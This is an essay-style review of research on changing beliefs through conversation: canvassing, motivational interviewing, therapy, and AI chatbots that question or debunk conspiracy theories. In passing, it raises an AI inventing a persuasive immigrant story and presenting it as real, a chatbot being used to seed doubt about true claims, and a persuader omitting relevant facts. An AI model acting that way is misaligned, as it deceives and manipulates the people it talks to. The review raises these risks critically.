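Removing the exchange of stories from the immigration script also removed most of the sympathetic listening. *Listen for a change?* tests the two separately. In its experiment, professional canvassers had ten-minute video conversations about unauthorised immigration with 1,485 Americans. The experiment independently randomised whether the canvasser told a persuasive story about an undocumented immigrant and whether the canvasser listened attentively and without judgment.

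The story reduced prejudice and changed policy views, and the effects were still there five weeks later. Good listening improved participants' opinion of the canvasser and made them think more about what they heard, but it did not make the story more persuasive. *Harmony in Political Discourse* (2025) similarly reports several studies in which good listening made people more open to their political opponents but left their political attitudes unchanged.

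These results count against the theory that people will reconsider once they no longer feel judged. Listening may still help keep a conversation going, since a voter on a doorstep can end it at any moment. The participants in the video experiment, by contrast, had signed up for a study. *Which Narrative Strategies Durably Reduce Prejudice?* (Kalla and Broockman, 2023) compared ways of using stories and found support for "perspective-getting", in which the voter hears about the experiences of someone from the group in question. This fits the earlier result that a video about a stranger worked about as well as the same video combined with the voter's and canvasser's own stories.

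Deep canvassing does not always work. Kalla and Broockman mention an experiment on abortion in which the stories failed to persuade. *Can Deep Canvassing Promote Anti-Carceral Attitudes?* (2025) reports a trial of conversations about sending fewer people to jail. A week later, support for this had risen, whether or not the canvasser had talked about racism. But the effects held up poorly after voters saw an opposing message and after six months, whereas the Miami effect had survived an opposing advertisement and was still present after three months.

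### An AI as the canvasser

Training canvassers and sending them door to door is expensive, so researchers have tried using an AI instead. In *Deep Canvassing Using AI Reduces Prejudice Toward Undocumented Immigrants*, Costello, Pennycook and colleagues randomly assigned 1,108 American adults to talk with a language model about immigration or about smartphones. Right after the chat, the immigration group showed less prejudice (*d* = −0.12) and more support for pro-immigration policies (*d* = 0.14). Five weeks later, during the 2024 election campaign, their prejudice was still 2.56 points lower on a scale from 0 to 100.

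These effects are close in size to those of human canvassers. The strongest predictor of change was a sequence in which the AI asked about the participant's experience with immigrants, the participant said they had none, and the AI told a concrete story about an immigrant. Exchanges that only gave information did not predict change. This agrees with the doorstep experiment but is weaker evidence, because the researchers did not randomise who heard a story, and people who say they have no experience of immigrants may be easier to persuade anyway.

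A canvasser can tell a story about a friend and answer questions about them, but a language model has no friends. If it makes up a story about an immigrant and presents it as real, a participant who is persuaded by it has changed their mind for a false reason.

*Can AI Help Reduce Prejudice?* (Crabtree, Holbein and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 1,430 Americans had a short chat about transgender rights with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, and 1,447 had no chat. The model fitted its arguments to each person's moral values, for example by stressing fairness or respect for authority. The chats raised support for transgender rights by between 0.09 and 0.29 standard deviations, depending on the question, but much of the increase had disappeared a week later. In the chat group, 12.2 per cent of people dropped out, compared with 1.5 per cent of the others, though the result held when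 the researchers adjusted for this difference.

Dropout was a bigger problem in *Deep canvassing with automated conversational agents* (Offer-Westort, Liu and colleagues, 2026). The chatbot detected the topic of each message and replied with suitable passages that people had written in advance, based on the scripts from the Miami trial. The estimated effects were positive after statistical adjustment, but when the researchers calculated the range of effects that the missing answers would allow, it included zero.

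### Motivational interviewing and vaccines

Motivational interviewing began as a treatment for substance abuse. A counsellor who argues with a heavy drinker tends to hear reasons for drinking, so the counsellor tries to draw out the client's own reasons for stopping. Fasce, Mustață and colleagues (2025), in *A field test of empathetic refutational and motivational interviewing*, describe a version for vaccination with four steps:

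1. Build trust without judging.
2. Find out what matters most in this person's hesitation.
3. Ask permission to give information, give it, and ask what the person makes of it.
4. Accept that the decision is theirs.

Suppose a mother worries that getting several vaccines at once will overwhelm her baby's immune system. The midwife asks what she has heard, and then whether she would like to know what studies have found. If she says yes, the midwife briefly explains the findings and asks how they fit with her worry. The midwife also listens for anything the mother says in favour of vaccination, such as a fear of whooping cough, and encourages her to say more about it.

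Motivational interviewing's reputation in vaccination comes largely from maternity wards in Quebec, where counsellors spoke with mothers soon after they had given birth. Gagneur, Lemaître and colleagues (2018), in *A postpartum vaccination promotion intervention using motivational interviewing techniques*, reported that more infants received their vaccines on schedule in the short term. A change in behaviour is more impressive than a change in survey answers. A report of a later French trial gives the Quebec gain as 6 percentage points after seven months. But according to *Psychological mechanisms and interventions directed at vaccination attitudes*, the control group in a long-term follow-up of the programme consisted of mothers whom the researchers had screened out or who had not consented. This is a serious weakness, because mothers who decline a talk about vaccines may well be less inclined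 to vaccinate in the first place.

*Promoting vaccination in maternity wards* (Gagneur, Battista and colleagues, 2019) measured mothers' vaccine hesitancy and intention to vaccinate before and after the interview in several Quebec hospitals. Hesitancy scores fell by about 40 per cent. The study was part of a randomised trial but had no control group of its own. Quebec had already begun extending the interviews to all its maternity wards in 2017.

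The French trial shows how much a control group matters. Verger, Cogordan and colleagues (2023), in *A postpartum intervention for vaccination promotion by midwives using motivational interviews*, randomly assigned 733 mothers to either a 10 to 30 minute interview with a trained midwife or a four-page leaflet. On a hesitancy scale from 0 to 100, the interview group fell 11.4 points, from 34.8 to 23.4, and the leaflet group fell 5.6 points, from 33.2 to 27.6. The interview therefore reduced hesitancy by 5.8 points more than the leaflet did, about half the effect that a before-and-after comparison of the interviewed mothers alone would suggest.

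The interview's advantage over the leaflet was largest among the most hesitant mothers, at 9.9 points, and was 9.3 points among those with no education beyond high school. On a scale from 1 to 10, the intention to vaccinate at two months rose by 0.6 points more in the interview group than in the leaflet group. Most mothers answered both questionnaires on the same day, and part of the gain may reflect a wish to please, since a long talk with a midwife creates more pressure to do so than a leaflet does. These results cover attitudes and intentions on the ward, not whether the babies were later vaccinated.

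Trials that count vaccinations have been less encouraging. *A Cluster Randomized Trial of a Vaccination Communication Educational Intervention* (Seal, Kaplan and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned half of ten health facilities for American veterans to offer staff training in the method. Among 338,718 patients, the odds of getting a COVID-19 vaccine in the next year were 1.16 times as high at the facilities with training, but the plausible range was 0.89 to 1.50, so the training may have had no effect.

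This trial tested whether training staff raises vaccination across a health system, which is much harder than persuading someone in a conversation. Some training sessions lasted only ten minutes, and few people came to the optional monthly practice. By contrast, the French midwives took a five-and-a-half-hour online course, attended a two-and-a-half-day workshop and practised for a month with feedback. Most of the veterans had also completed their first course of COVID-19 vaccines before the trial began.

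Labbé, Bacon and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing vaccine hesitancy*, pooled four randomised trials of motivational approaches. People in the motivational groups were 7 per cent more likely to get vaccinated than those given usual care (range: 22 per cent less likely to 45 per cent more likely). In 55 trials of plain education, the figure was 10 per cent (range: 3 to 16). Labbé and colleagues had expected the motivational approach to do better, but the evidence does not show that it does, though four trials are too few to rule it out.

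### Affirming the person and correcting the claim

Motivational interviewing does not include refuting false beliefs. *Piloting short empathetic refutational interview modules in clinical training* reports that health workers have asked for training in dealing with misinformation, which the method does not provide. Dawn Holford and colleagues developed the empathetic refutational interview to fill this gap.

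The doctor starts the interview with open questions to try to find the "attitude root" of an objection, meaning the fear, distrust or conviction behind it. The doctor then affirms what is reasonable in the patient's position without endorsing the false claim. Next, the doctor explains why the claim is wrong, offers another explanation that does not challenge the root, and finally gives facts about the vaccine. For example, if a patient says that drug companies invented a disease to make money, the doctor might agree that companies have sometimes put profit before patients, then explain how researchers with no stake in the vaccine have studied the disease.

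Holford and colleagues tested the idea in online experiments, summarised by Fasce and colleagues, in which participants judged a simulated conversation between a doctor and a patient. Vaccine-hesitant participants found the doctor more compelling, and were more trusting and open, when the refutation came with empathy than when it was general or only tailored to the objection. These are opinions about a doctor, and people can like a doctor's manner without believing what the doctor says.

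Fasce and colleagues then tried the empathetic refutational interview in Romanian clinics. Thirty general practitioners learned either this method or motivational interviewing, or had no training, and then spoke with 334 hesitant patients about influenza and HPV vaccines. At first glance both methods did very well, as positive attitudes to vaccines rose by 1.23 points with the refutational interview and 0.96 with motivational interviewing, compared with 0.28 with untrained doctors.

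But the patients of the doctors trained in refutation had started out far more negative, which left them more room to improve and made regression to the mean more likely. Once the researchers adjusted for starting scores and differences between doctors, neither method had a reliable effect on attitudes. Patients were still more willing to get vaccinated after the refutational interview than with untrained doctors. Only motivational interviewing reliably increased the number of appointments, though the estimates for the two methods were close. Neither method made a reliable difference to whether patients reported still having doubts about vaccination.

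In interviews, one of the doctors who had learned motivational interviewing said they no longer contradicted patients: "I always say: 'Yes, it's true'." The doctor would then present another side. This softer approach is risky because a patient who hears a doctor confirm a false claim might well remember the confirmation and forget the rest.

### Testing a delusion together with the patient

Cognitive therapists face an extreme form of this problem when they treat patients with persecutory delusions, which are firm, unfounded beliefs that others intend to harm them. Telling the patient that the belief is false rarely helps, and can make the therapist look like part of the plot. Simply agreeing, as a chatbot might, could make things worse. Therapists instead treat the belief as a hypothesis that they and the patient can investigate together, an approach called collaborative empiricism.

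Suppose a man believes that his neighbours plan to attack him. He goes out only at night, with his hood up. He thinks these precautions are why he hasn't been attacked, so every safe evening leaves the belief intact. The therapist asks how sure he is, what he has noticed and what else might explain it. Together they write down what each explanation predicts about a walk to the shop in daylight without the hood. He takes the walk, perhaps with the therapist at first, and they compare what happened with the predictions. The walk supplies new evidence, so the therapist, unlike Socrates, does not depend on what the man already believes. The man also gathers this evidence himself, so he does not have to take the therapist's word for it.

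The Feeling Safe trial, which Freeman, Emsley and colleagues published in *The Lancet Psychiatry* in 2021, tested a treatment built around this kind of learning. Its 130 patients had held a persecutory delusion for at least three months and were at least 60 per cent sure of it. They were randomly assigned to the Feeling Safe programme or to befriending, in which the same therapists offered friendly conversation without treating the delusion. Befriending is a demanding control condition because it provides the same warmth and attention.

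After six months, patients in the Feeling Safe group were 10.7 percentage points less sure of their delusion than those in the befriending group, with a plausible range from 1.6 to 19.8. This measure is a belief rating, like those in the conspiracy experiments. The effect size was 0.86, though here too, enrolling only people who held the belief raises the figure. The programme also helped patients sleep better, worry less and gain confidence, so the trial cannot show how much of the change came from testing the belief.

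In *Therapist use of Socratic questioning predicts session-to-session symptom change in cognitive therapy for depression*, Braun, Strunk and colleagues (2015) rated how much Socratic questioning therapists used in the first three sessions with 55 depressed patients. When a therapist used one standard deviation more of it, the patient's score on a standard depression questionnaire, which runs from 0 to 63, was about 1.5 points lower at the next session. The difference is small, but it comes from a single session.

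The link remained when the researchers took account of how well therapist and patient were getting on. It also appeared between sessions with the same patient, so it does not just reflect differences between patients. However, therapists chose when to ask questions, and may have asked more on days when the patient was already thinking more clearly. The study measured symptoms of depression, which can improve without the patient giving up a mistaken belief.

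## Experiments on questioning without supplying facts

Street epistemologists only ask questions, so any change of mind has to come from what the believer already knows, whereas a therapist who questions a patient about a delusion can also help him gather new evidence. For years the only evidence for street epistemology was anecdotal, because holding long conversations with a large sample of believers cost too much. Having a chatbot ask the questions removes most of that cost.

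### The street epistemology chatbot

Meyer, Enders and colleagues (2024) ran the first sizeable test, reported in *Using an AI-powered “street epistemologist” chatbot and reflection tasks*. They surveyed 2,036 Americans, using quotas to match the population on age, sex, race, income and education. Each person rated seven conspiracy theories from 0 (total disagreement) to 10 (full agreement). The theories included claims that a conspiracy killed President Kennedy, that climate change is a hoax, and that Taylor Swift's relationship with a football player was part of a plot to re-elect Joe Biden.

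For each believer, the researchers picked a theory the person had rated at least 6 and as close to 8 as possible. They wanted people who believed the theory but probably had some doubts. A quarter of the participants considered a harmless statement about food instead. The main analysis covers 1,236 people who agreed with at least one statement.

The conspiracy believers were randomly assigned to one of three tasks. Some chatted for about five minutes with Chip, a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-4. Others wrote down their reasons for believing the theory, and the rest wrote down their reservations about it. Everyone then rated the same statement again.

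Chip was instructed to be friendly and humble, to ask one question at a time, and never to praise or judge an answer. It followed the usual steps of street epistemology but also looked for contradictions, as Socrates did, and asked people how they would view evidence against their belief. Participants knew beforehand that Chip would not state facts or offer opinions.

Meyer and colleagues reprint two of the conversations. In one, a participant believed that someone had murdered the financier Jeffrey Epstein to protect his associates. Chip asked where the belief came from, and the participant mentioned years of "chatter". Asked about doubts, the participant said that "we will never know the truth", but would accept undeniable proof of the official account. Chip had no proof, so it summarised the discussion and said goodbye. In the other, a participant believed that the US drug regulator was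 hiding natural cures. When Chip asked for evidence, the participant talked about crime in New York.

All three tasks lowered belief by a small but statistically significant amount, and no two of them differed significantly. Judging by the regression coefficients that Meyer and colleagues report, the average rating fell by roughly 0.4 points after the chat or after listing reasons, and by roughly 0.7 points after listing reservations. These correspond to effect sizes of about 0.2 to 0.3.

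The trial had only about 300 people per group, so it could easily have missed a difference of 0.3 points, nearly as large as the effect of the chat. It therefore does not show that the three tasks work equally well, but it gives no sign that a conversation adds anything to a few minutes of writing alone.

A more serious problem is that the trial had no control group that skipped the reflection. The researchers picked each statement because the person had rated it highly, so a second rating would tend to be lower anyway. In the conspiracy experiment by Costello and colleagues, the control group also had to start with high ratings, and its average fell by 1.4 points out of 100, or 0.14 points on Chip's scale. This suggests that regression to the mean explains only part of the fall, though the comparison is rough because those participants had named their own theories. Compliance may explain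 some of the rest, since someone who has just listed their doubts for a researcher can guess that the next rating should be lower. The researchers also did not check the ratings again later.

In Costello and colleagues' experiment, both groups wrote out their evidence before giving their first rating. If spelling out reasons creates doubt, that doubt had already lowered the starting rating of about 80, and the debunking dialogue's 13-point effect was in addition to it.

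### Doubt about harmless claims

People in the food group wrote down their reservations about a claim, such as that spicy food is good for the metabolism. Their belief in the claim fell by roughly 0.4 points, about as much as belief in conspiracy theories fell after a chat with Chip. Meyer and colleagues conclude that the effect of reflection is not limited to conspiracy theories or false statements, and that reflection could weaken true beliefs too, at least for a while.

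If questioning lowers belief in true claims as much as in false ones, it leaves people more doubtful without improving their discernment.

Chip's questions carried no information about whether a claim was true. The researchers inserted each theory into the same instructions and could have inserted any true statement just as easily. A person who had picked up a true belief from chatter would have answered much as the Epstein believer did. Questions can improve discernment only if people find better reasons for their true beliefs than for their false ones, and the trial offers little evidence that they do.

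The result is more favourable when the food group is compared with its closest match, the group that wrote down reservations about a conspiracy theory. Both groups wrote down reservations, but belief fell by 0.3 points more in the conspiracy theory group. The difference just misses statistical significance. If it is real, people have stronger reservations about conspiracy theories than about spicy food, and asking for reservations improves discernment slightly. The chatbot's advantage over the food task was only 0.06 points.

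If people are too sure of most things, as a defender of questioning could argue, then a general loss of confidence is an improvement. It would help someone who is 90 per cent sure of claims that are right 60 per cent of the time. But a person who is 60 per cent sure of claims that are right 90 per cent of the time needs more confidence, which a questioner who supplies no facts cannot provide.

Meyer and colleagues see ethical advantages in the method, because it leaves people to judge for themselves and because a chatbot that states no facts cannot mislead anyone with invented ones. They also warn that somebody could use such a chatbot to make people doubt true political claims. Fact-checkers would have no false statements to identify, because the chatbot would never assert anything.

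### The people who did not change their minds

Before the tasks, participants rated their agreement with four general statements, including one that secret plots control much of our lives. The researchers used these ratings to divide participants into thirds. The most conspiracy-minded third showed no significant change after any task. Meyer and colleagues point out that these are the people policymakers most want to reach, and that a few of the estimates point weakly towards stronger belief afterwards.

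But the most conspiracy-minded people did not change their ratings of food claims either, so their resistance may have little to do with conspiracy theories. Agreeing with any of the four statements counted as conspiracy thinking, so people who tend to agree with whatever a survey says would also have scored high. The trend is modest. Ratings fell about 0.2 points less for each extra point on the five-point conspiracy scale, both for people who talked to Chip and for people who wrote about food, and in the food group this could be due to chance.

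The researchers had also asked people how important it was to them that their view of the statement was accurate. Strangely, those who answered "extremely important" showed no significant change after any task, while those who cared least changed after all of them. In the chatbot group, ratings fell by about a third of a point less for each step up the five-point importance scale.

The people who most wanted to be accurate did not gain the most from the questions, although they should have if questioning helped people find their errors. Meyer and colleagues suspect that people took the question about wanting to be accurate to mean "How sure are you that your view is accurate?" If so, the result shows only that firm beliefs are harder to change. Alternatively, people who care about accuracy may have already considered the objections and had no new doubts to find. In either case, the questions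 mostly weakened beliefs that people already held loosely, whether or not those beliefs were false.

### The illusion of explanatory depth

To explain why a question might weaken a belief, Meyer and colleagues draw on the illusion of explanatory depth, the false sense of understanding that people have about things such as toilets and combination locks. Most people think they understand how a toilet works. When a researcher asks them to explain step by step how pressing the handle empties the bowl and why the water then stops, many find that they cannot, and they rate their understanding lower. A conspiracy believer might have a similar experience when asked how hundreds of officials coordinated a plot and kept it quiet.

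Fernbach, Rogers and colleagues (2013), in *Political Extremism Is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding*, applied the idea to politics. In their first experiment, 198 Americans rated from 1 to 7 how well they understood six policies, such as a cap-and-trade system for carbon emissions. They then explained in detail how two of the policies would work, and their average rating fell from 3.82 to 3.45.

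Their positions also became more moderate. The researchers measured extremity as the distance from the middle of a seven-point scale, from 0 (neutral) to 3 (most strongly for or against the policy). Average extremity fell from 1.41 to 1.28 among people who gave their position both before and after explaining. Some of them may have felt obliged to soften their view after a poor explanation, so a separate group stated a position only afterwards, and its average was 1.19.

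A second experiment, with 112 people, compared explaining how a policy works with listing reasons for one's position on it. Explaining again moderated people's positions, but listing reasons did not. To explain cap-and-trade, a supporter must say how a limit on permits would change what a power company does. A supporter giving reasons can say that we owe it to our grandchildren, which takes no knowledge of the policy.

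In the third experiment, participants could donate a 20-cent bonus to a group that campaigned for or against the policy. Among people with the strongest views, those who had explained the policy were less likely to donate than those who had listed reasons.

This theory does not fit the chatbot trial well. If doubt comes from failing to explain how something works, people who only list their reasons should keep their beliefs, as they did in the second experiment. But Meyer and colleagues found that listing reasons lowered belief about as much as talking to Chip. Either some other kind of reflection lowered belief, or the fall had little to do with reflection.

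The political findings have also replicated poorly. FORRT's *Political Extremism is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists two attempts to repeat them and classes both as failures. The first, published in 2021, consisted of three experiments with just over 1,000 people in total. Participants again felt that they understood a policy less after trying to explain it, but none of the key effects on their political views was statistically significant.

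The second attempt found the opposite of the original result. *Puncturing the Knowledge Illusion Does Not Reduce Policy and Political Extremism* (Walker, Zhang and Cheng, 2024) studied 5,139 people in Hong Kong after the city's period of political conflict, and asked about more controversial policies. People took more extreme positions when they explained their understanding of a policy. When an issue is divisive, people may treat a request for an explanation as a chance to argue their case. Fernbach and colleagues cite earlier research in which people who justified a position became more extreme.

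People tend to be prejudiced against groups whose views seem unlike their own. *I Know That I Know Nothing* tested whether this tendency weakens in people who have discovered how little they understand about policy. The researchers expected that it would, but an initial preregistered experiment with 296 people did not support the prediction.

People seem to notice gaps in their knowledge when they try to explain something, but they do not reliably change their opinions as a result. All these experiments also measured policy positions or prejudice, and a milder opinion on carbon permits, for example, would not be a corrected belief. Someone can recognise that they do not understand a policy and still have good reason to trust the economists who recommend it.

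### Asking compared with telling

*It Matters How You Say It* (Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues, 2026) compared how well questions and statements correct errors by giving 98 people both and checking their answers against the facts. For each of 40 claims, participants chose true or false and said how sure they were. They could then ask for advice and revise their answer, and they asked in 77 per cent of cases. The advice came in eight styles, with five claims for each.

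One style gave the key evidence directly. Another explained it step by step. For the claim that the Great Wall of China contains reinforced concrete, the step-by-step advice reasoned that the wall had to withstand only swords and spears, that it therefore probably predated modern machines, and that builders in those days used mostly stone or earth. The Socratic style asked about something missing from the evidence. For the claim that Phil Knight created the company ASICS, the advice was "How are Nike and ASICS connected?" (Knight co-founded Nike.)

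Across all styles, participants got 56 per cent of the claims right before advice and 72 per cent after it. Step-by-step explanation raised accuracy by 21.6 percentage points, and direct answers also produced a large gain. Socratic questioning produced no detectable improvement (*p* = 0.57; chance alone would produce a change at least that large more than half the time). The share of revisions that moved towards the right verdict exceeded the share that moved away from it by 55.8 percentage points after direct answers and by 6.7 points after Socratic questions.

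Participants also spent 18 seconds more on each claim with Socratic advice than with a direct answer, and some complained about being left with a question. Yet their confidence rose after advice in every style, even though Socratic advice did not improve their answers. Chip's questions, by contrast, had made people less sure of their beliefs.

The accuracy figures are weaker evidence than they look. With only five claims per style, each claim counts for 20 percentage points, so the gain from step-by-step explanation is about one more correct answer per person. Each style also came with the same five claims for every participant. If the Socratic style happened to get claims that were hard to work out, the experiment could not separate the effect of the questions from the difficulty of the claims.

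Another problem is that 26 of the 40 claims were false. Someone who answered "false" every time would score 65 per cent, nine points more than participants scored before receiving advice. Any style that made people suspicious could therefore raise their scores without making them better at telling true claims from false ones. One style mixed the facts with obvious nonsense, such as a baseball player's career in underwater ping-pong, and accuracy still rose by 17.7 points. Sabouri and colleagues acknowledge that the misleading styles might have succeeded because participants became more likely to answer "false" in general.

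This was also a hard test for the Socratic method, because the researchers wrote each question in advance and nobody followed up on the answer. Socrates needed many questions to show the boy his mistake about the square, and each one depended on the boy's last reply. A person who does not know that Knight co-founded Nike cannot get far with a single question about how Nike and ASICS are connected. The direct answer gave people a fact that the question left out, so the experiment mainly shows that people judge trivia better when they have the relevant information. Most participants also probably had no attachment to their first answers, unlike someone who has believed in a conspiracy for years.

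No known trial randomly assigns people who hold a false belief either to an AI that only questions them or to one that answers their reasons with evidence. Recent work on Socratic AI has often not used human participants. *Tackling the Root of Misinformation by Teaching Laypeople about Logical Fallacies* (2026) describes LFTutor, an AI tutor that uses Socratic questions to teach people to recognise bad arguments. The researchers tested it on simulated students and had another language model grade 1,000 of the conversations. On average, LFTutor passed 84.5 per cent of the grading model's checks, compared with 31.2 per cent for a basic tutor that used the same underlying model.

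Those grades measure how well the tutor conducts a lesson, not whether anyone gives up a false belief. They also point to the difficulty of keeping a conversation on its subject, which Chip had too when a question about drug regulation led to an answer about crime. LFTutor passed the check for keeping to the subject in 84.6 per cent of conversations with ordinary simulated students, but in only 38 per cent with simulated students designed to wander off it.

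## Experiments in which an AI argues against a false belief

Chip could ask the Epstein believer what would count as proof but could not offer any. In the best-known experiments on AI and mistaken beliefs, the model reads a person's evidence and argues against it with facts.

Many psychologists would have expected this to fail. According to one popular account, people believe conspiracy theories because the theories meet a need, such as feeling in control or special, that facts don't address. Costello and colleagues suspected that earlier debunking had been too general. One person who believes that the US government planned the attacks of 11 September 2001 may point to the collapse of a third tower that no plane hit, while another may point to President Bush's calm reaction to the news. A standard rebuttal about the tower doesn't address the second person's reason. Committed believers also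 often know more details than the people who argue with them.

### Three rounds about a person's own evidence

In the 2024 study in *Science*, participants described a conspiracy theory they found credible and explained what had convinced them. GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, condensed the theory into one sentence, which they rated from 0 to 100. The analysis left out people who rated it below 50, people who had not described a conspiracy theory, and people whose theory the model had summarised wrongly. About seven in ten participants in the first experiment remained.

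That experiment began by asking participants about 15 well-known conspiracy theories, which may have suggested ideas to them. The second experiment dropped the list and asked whether they found any such theories compelling. About two-thirds still named one they believed. The researchers also disabled copying and pasting, so participants could not easily have a chatbot write their answers.

A random 60 per cent of the believers then discussed their theory with the model, while the rest discussed something unrelated. For the first group, the system prompt contained the theory, the person's evidence and their rating, along with an instruction to "very effectively persuade" them to give up the belief. The model replied to the evidence, the participant answered, and after three rounds the participant rated the same sentence again. The conversation took 8.4 minutes on average, and many of the model's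 replies were hundreds of words long. Participants knew they were talking to an AI.

### How far belief fell and how long it stayed down

In the original analysis, belief fell by 21.4 per cent in the first experiment and 19.4 per cent in the second, compared with 1.0 and 2.9 per cent in the control groups. After adjustment for starting ratings, the debunking dialogue lowered belief by 16.8 points more than the unrelated chat in the first experiment and 12.3 points more in the second. The difference was 11.0 points in another sample from Lucid, a survey company whose respondents tend to be less attentive.

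The first experiment partly tests whether people were only rejecting the AI's wording of their theory, because 303 participants had named a theory that closely matched one of the 15 on the questionnaire. Their ratings of the questionnaire's wording fell 12.0 points more after the debunking dialogue than after the unrelated chat. So the change was not limited to the AI's wording, though it may have been somewhat smaller for other wordings.

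Committed believers changed too. The effect was 5.8 points (plausible range 0.3 to 11.4) among those who said the theory was extremely important to their view of the world, and 9.1 points among the tenth of participants who believed the most conspiracy theories. In the street epistemology trial, the most conspiracy-minded third showed no significant change after Chip's questions. The two studies differ in too many ways for a direct comparison, but the contrast suggests that evidence can persuade people whom questions alone do not.

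Costello and colleagues asked participants in the first experiment to rate their theory again 10 days and 2 months later. On average, the ratings differed by less than one point from those given straight after the chat. About 14 per cent did not complete the follow-up, but even if all of them had returned to their original belief, the effect would still be 12.7 points. The effect of the election fact-checks faded much faster, with only about a third remaining after two weeks. However, the evidence that the chat's effect lasts comes only from the first experiment, because the second had no follow-up.

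The dialogue also affected theories that nobody had discussed. Average belief in the 15 theories on the questionnaire fell by 3.1 points in the debunking group and rose by 1.6 points in the control group. For theories that a participant had believed at the start, the falls were 9.4 and 3.3 points, and the groups still differed by 5.3 points two months later. (Regression to the mean probably explains the control group's fall.)

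Since all 15 theories are false, these ratings cannot show whether people had simply become more doubtful of everything. A slightly better test comes from the 1.2 per cent of participants who named a true theory, such as MK-Ultra, the CIA's secret programme of mind-control experiments. Their belief rose by an estimated 6.5 points, which differed significantly from the change for false theories. But the plausible range ran from a fall of 39 points to a rise of 52, so the estimate is little help in judging how well the dialogue protects true beliefs.

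A professional fact-checker rated 128 of the AI's claims from example conversations covering the 11 main types of theory. The checker judged 127 true, one misleading and none false, and found no political bias. This is reassuring, but if 1 per cent of the AI's claims were false, a sample of this size would still contain no false claims more than a quarter of the time. The checker also rated claims one by one, and an AI told to persuade could say only true things while omitting a fact that the listener would have wanted to know.

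### The errors in the data

In February 2026 the study won the Newcomb Cleveland Prize, awarded by the publisher of *Science*. In June the journal issued an expression of concern, a notice that warns readers about a paper while the editors investigate. Costello and his co-authors had themselves reported the problems a month earlier, according to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*.

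The notice, which Phelan reproduces, describes two faults. The rules for screening participants differed between the paper and the published analysis code, and an error in merging code had added extra rows to the public dataset. Both faults made it hard for other researchers to reproduce some of the exact figures. The authors gave *Science* a corrected analysis of the raw data and reported that the results matched the original in direction, statistical significance and substantive size.

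On 29 September 2026, Costello, Pennycook and Rand put corrected data in Dryad, a public archive. The original paper reported 2,190 believers. The corrected files contain 748 from the first experiment and 1,346 from the second, or 2,094 in total. Of these, 2,044 rated their belief both before and after the conversation and were included in the main analyses. According to the description of the corrected data, the fall in belief is still about 20 per cent and lasted two months.

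As of early December 2026, *Science* does not appear to have published the correction itself. More precise estimates, such as the 16.8 and 12.3 points, come from the original analysis and may shift a little, but a large shift is unlikely because the sample has shrunk by only about 4 per cent.

Other evidence does not depend on the faulty dataset. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the results in two independent experiments at Dartmouth College. Costello's own group has found similar immediate effects in new samples, including the fall from 80.5 to 65.9. Without the 2024 data, there would still be good evidence that belief falls straight after the conversation, but much weaker evidence that almost none of the effect fades within two months.

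### Theories about last week's news

Debunking requires evidence, and little is available in the days after a shocking event. In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) tested whether an AI could still reduce conspiracy beliefs in that period. They ran one experiment with 472 people 3 to 11 days after a gunman wounded Donald Trump at a rally in July 2024, and another with 1,042 people 6 to 8 days after the murder of Charlie Kirk, a conservative activist, in September 2025. The participants held conspiratorial views about the event they were asked about.

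Half the participants talked for at least five rounds with a Google model that tried to change their minds. A quarter read a fact sheet with 15 pieces of information from mainstream news organisations, and a quarter debated with an AI about cats and dogs. The debunking dialogue lowered belief more than the pet debate did, by 7.0 points in the Trump experiment and 7.5 in the Kirk experiment. It also lowered belief more than the fact sheet did, by 5.6 and 6.5 points respectively.

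These effects are roughly half as large as those for older theories. After the Trump shooting, when investigators had found almost nothing about the gunman's motives, the model offered less evidence than it does against older theories. It more often stressed how little anyone knew yet, asked what would change the person's mind, or recommended reliable sources. People became less confident that there had been a plot but did not trust the official explanation more, perhaps because officials had explained so little. In the Kirk experiment, trust in the official explanation did rise compared with the pet debate, but not reliably more than it rose after the fact sheet.

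The AI can also be wrong about recent events. In 34 of roughly 1,000 debunking conversations about Kirk, it told people that nobody had murdered him, presumably because its training data ended before his death. Such an error gives someone who believes a conspiracy theory good reason to distrust the AI. The near-perfect score in the 2024 fact-check therefore doesn't show that the AI is accurate about breaking news.

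Dropout also differed between groups in the Trump experiment, where 32 people left during or after the debunking dialogue, compared with 3 in the pet debate and none in the fact-sheet group. Costello and colleagues assumed that those who left had not changed their beliefs. Under the most pessimistic assumptions about who left, the dialogue still did better than the fact sheet in the Kirk experiment, but in the Trump experiment they could not rule out that it was no better.

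The follow-ups covered new events, so they do not show whether people still doubted their original theory. Two months after the Trump shooting, police found another gunman on one of Trump's properties. Among the 270 believers who answered a survey about it, those who had been through the debunking dialogue had about half the odds of thinking the truth would be hidden from most people. But a larger, preregistered follow-up after Kirk's murder, with 872 people, found no effect on conspiracy beliefs about an attack on a church in Michigan. Belief in popular conspiracy theories was 3.3 points lower in the debunking group, but this difference was no longer statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for which participants had returned for the follow-up. The second follow-up deserves more weight, so there is little evidence that debunking one rumour makes people less likely to believe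 the next.

### Beliefs tied to prejudice and party

Antisemitic conspiracy theories are centuries old and tied to hostility towards Jews, so belief in them should be hard to change if people defend beliefs that support their identity. The Anti-Defamation League, which campaigns against antisemitism, published *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, an experiment by Rabb, Levontin and colleagues with 1,224 Americans who believed at least one such theory. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, did the debunking.

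A standard rebuttal would miss many of the participants' explanations because they varied so much from person to person. When people defended the "Great Replacement", the theory that a plot is replacing white Christians with other groups, 60 per cent of the supporting claims were each made by only one participant. For the theory that Jews control government and the media, the figure was 44 per cent.

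The debunking dialogue lowered belief by 13.1 points more than a chat about working from home did, which is similar to its effect on other conspiracy theories. A third group read only a short statement that their belief had been identified as a dangerous conspiracy theory. The dialogue lowered belief by 9.3 points more than this statement did.

The warning group helps separate persuasion from compliance. Anyone who reads that their belief is dangerous can tell which answer the researchers would prefer, yet the warning lowered belief by only about 4 points. Rabb and colleagues conclude that a wish to please cannot explain the effect of the dialogue. That goes slightly too far, because an AI that argues for several rounds probably puts more pressure on people than a single statement does. But compliance would have to be more than three times as strong in the dialogue as in the warning group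 to account for the whole result.

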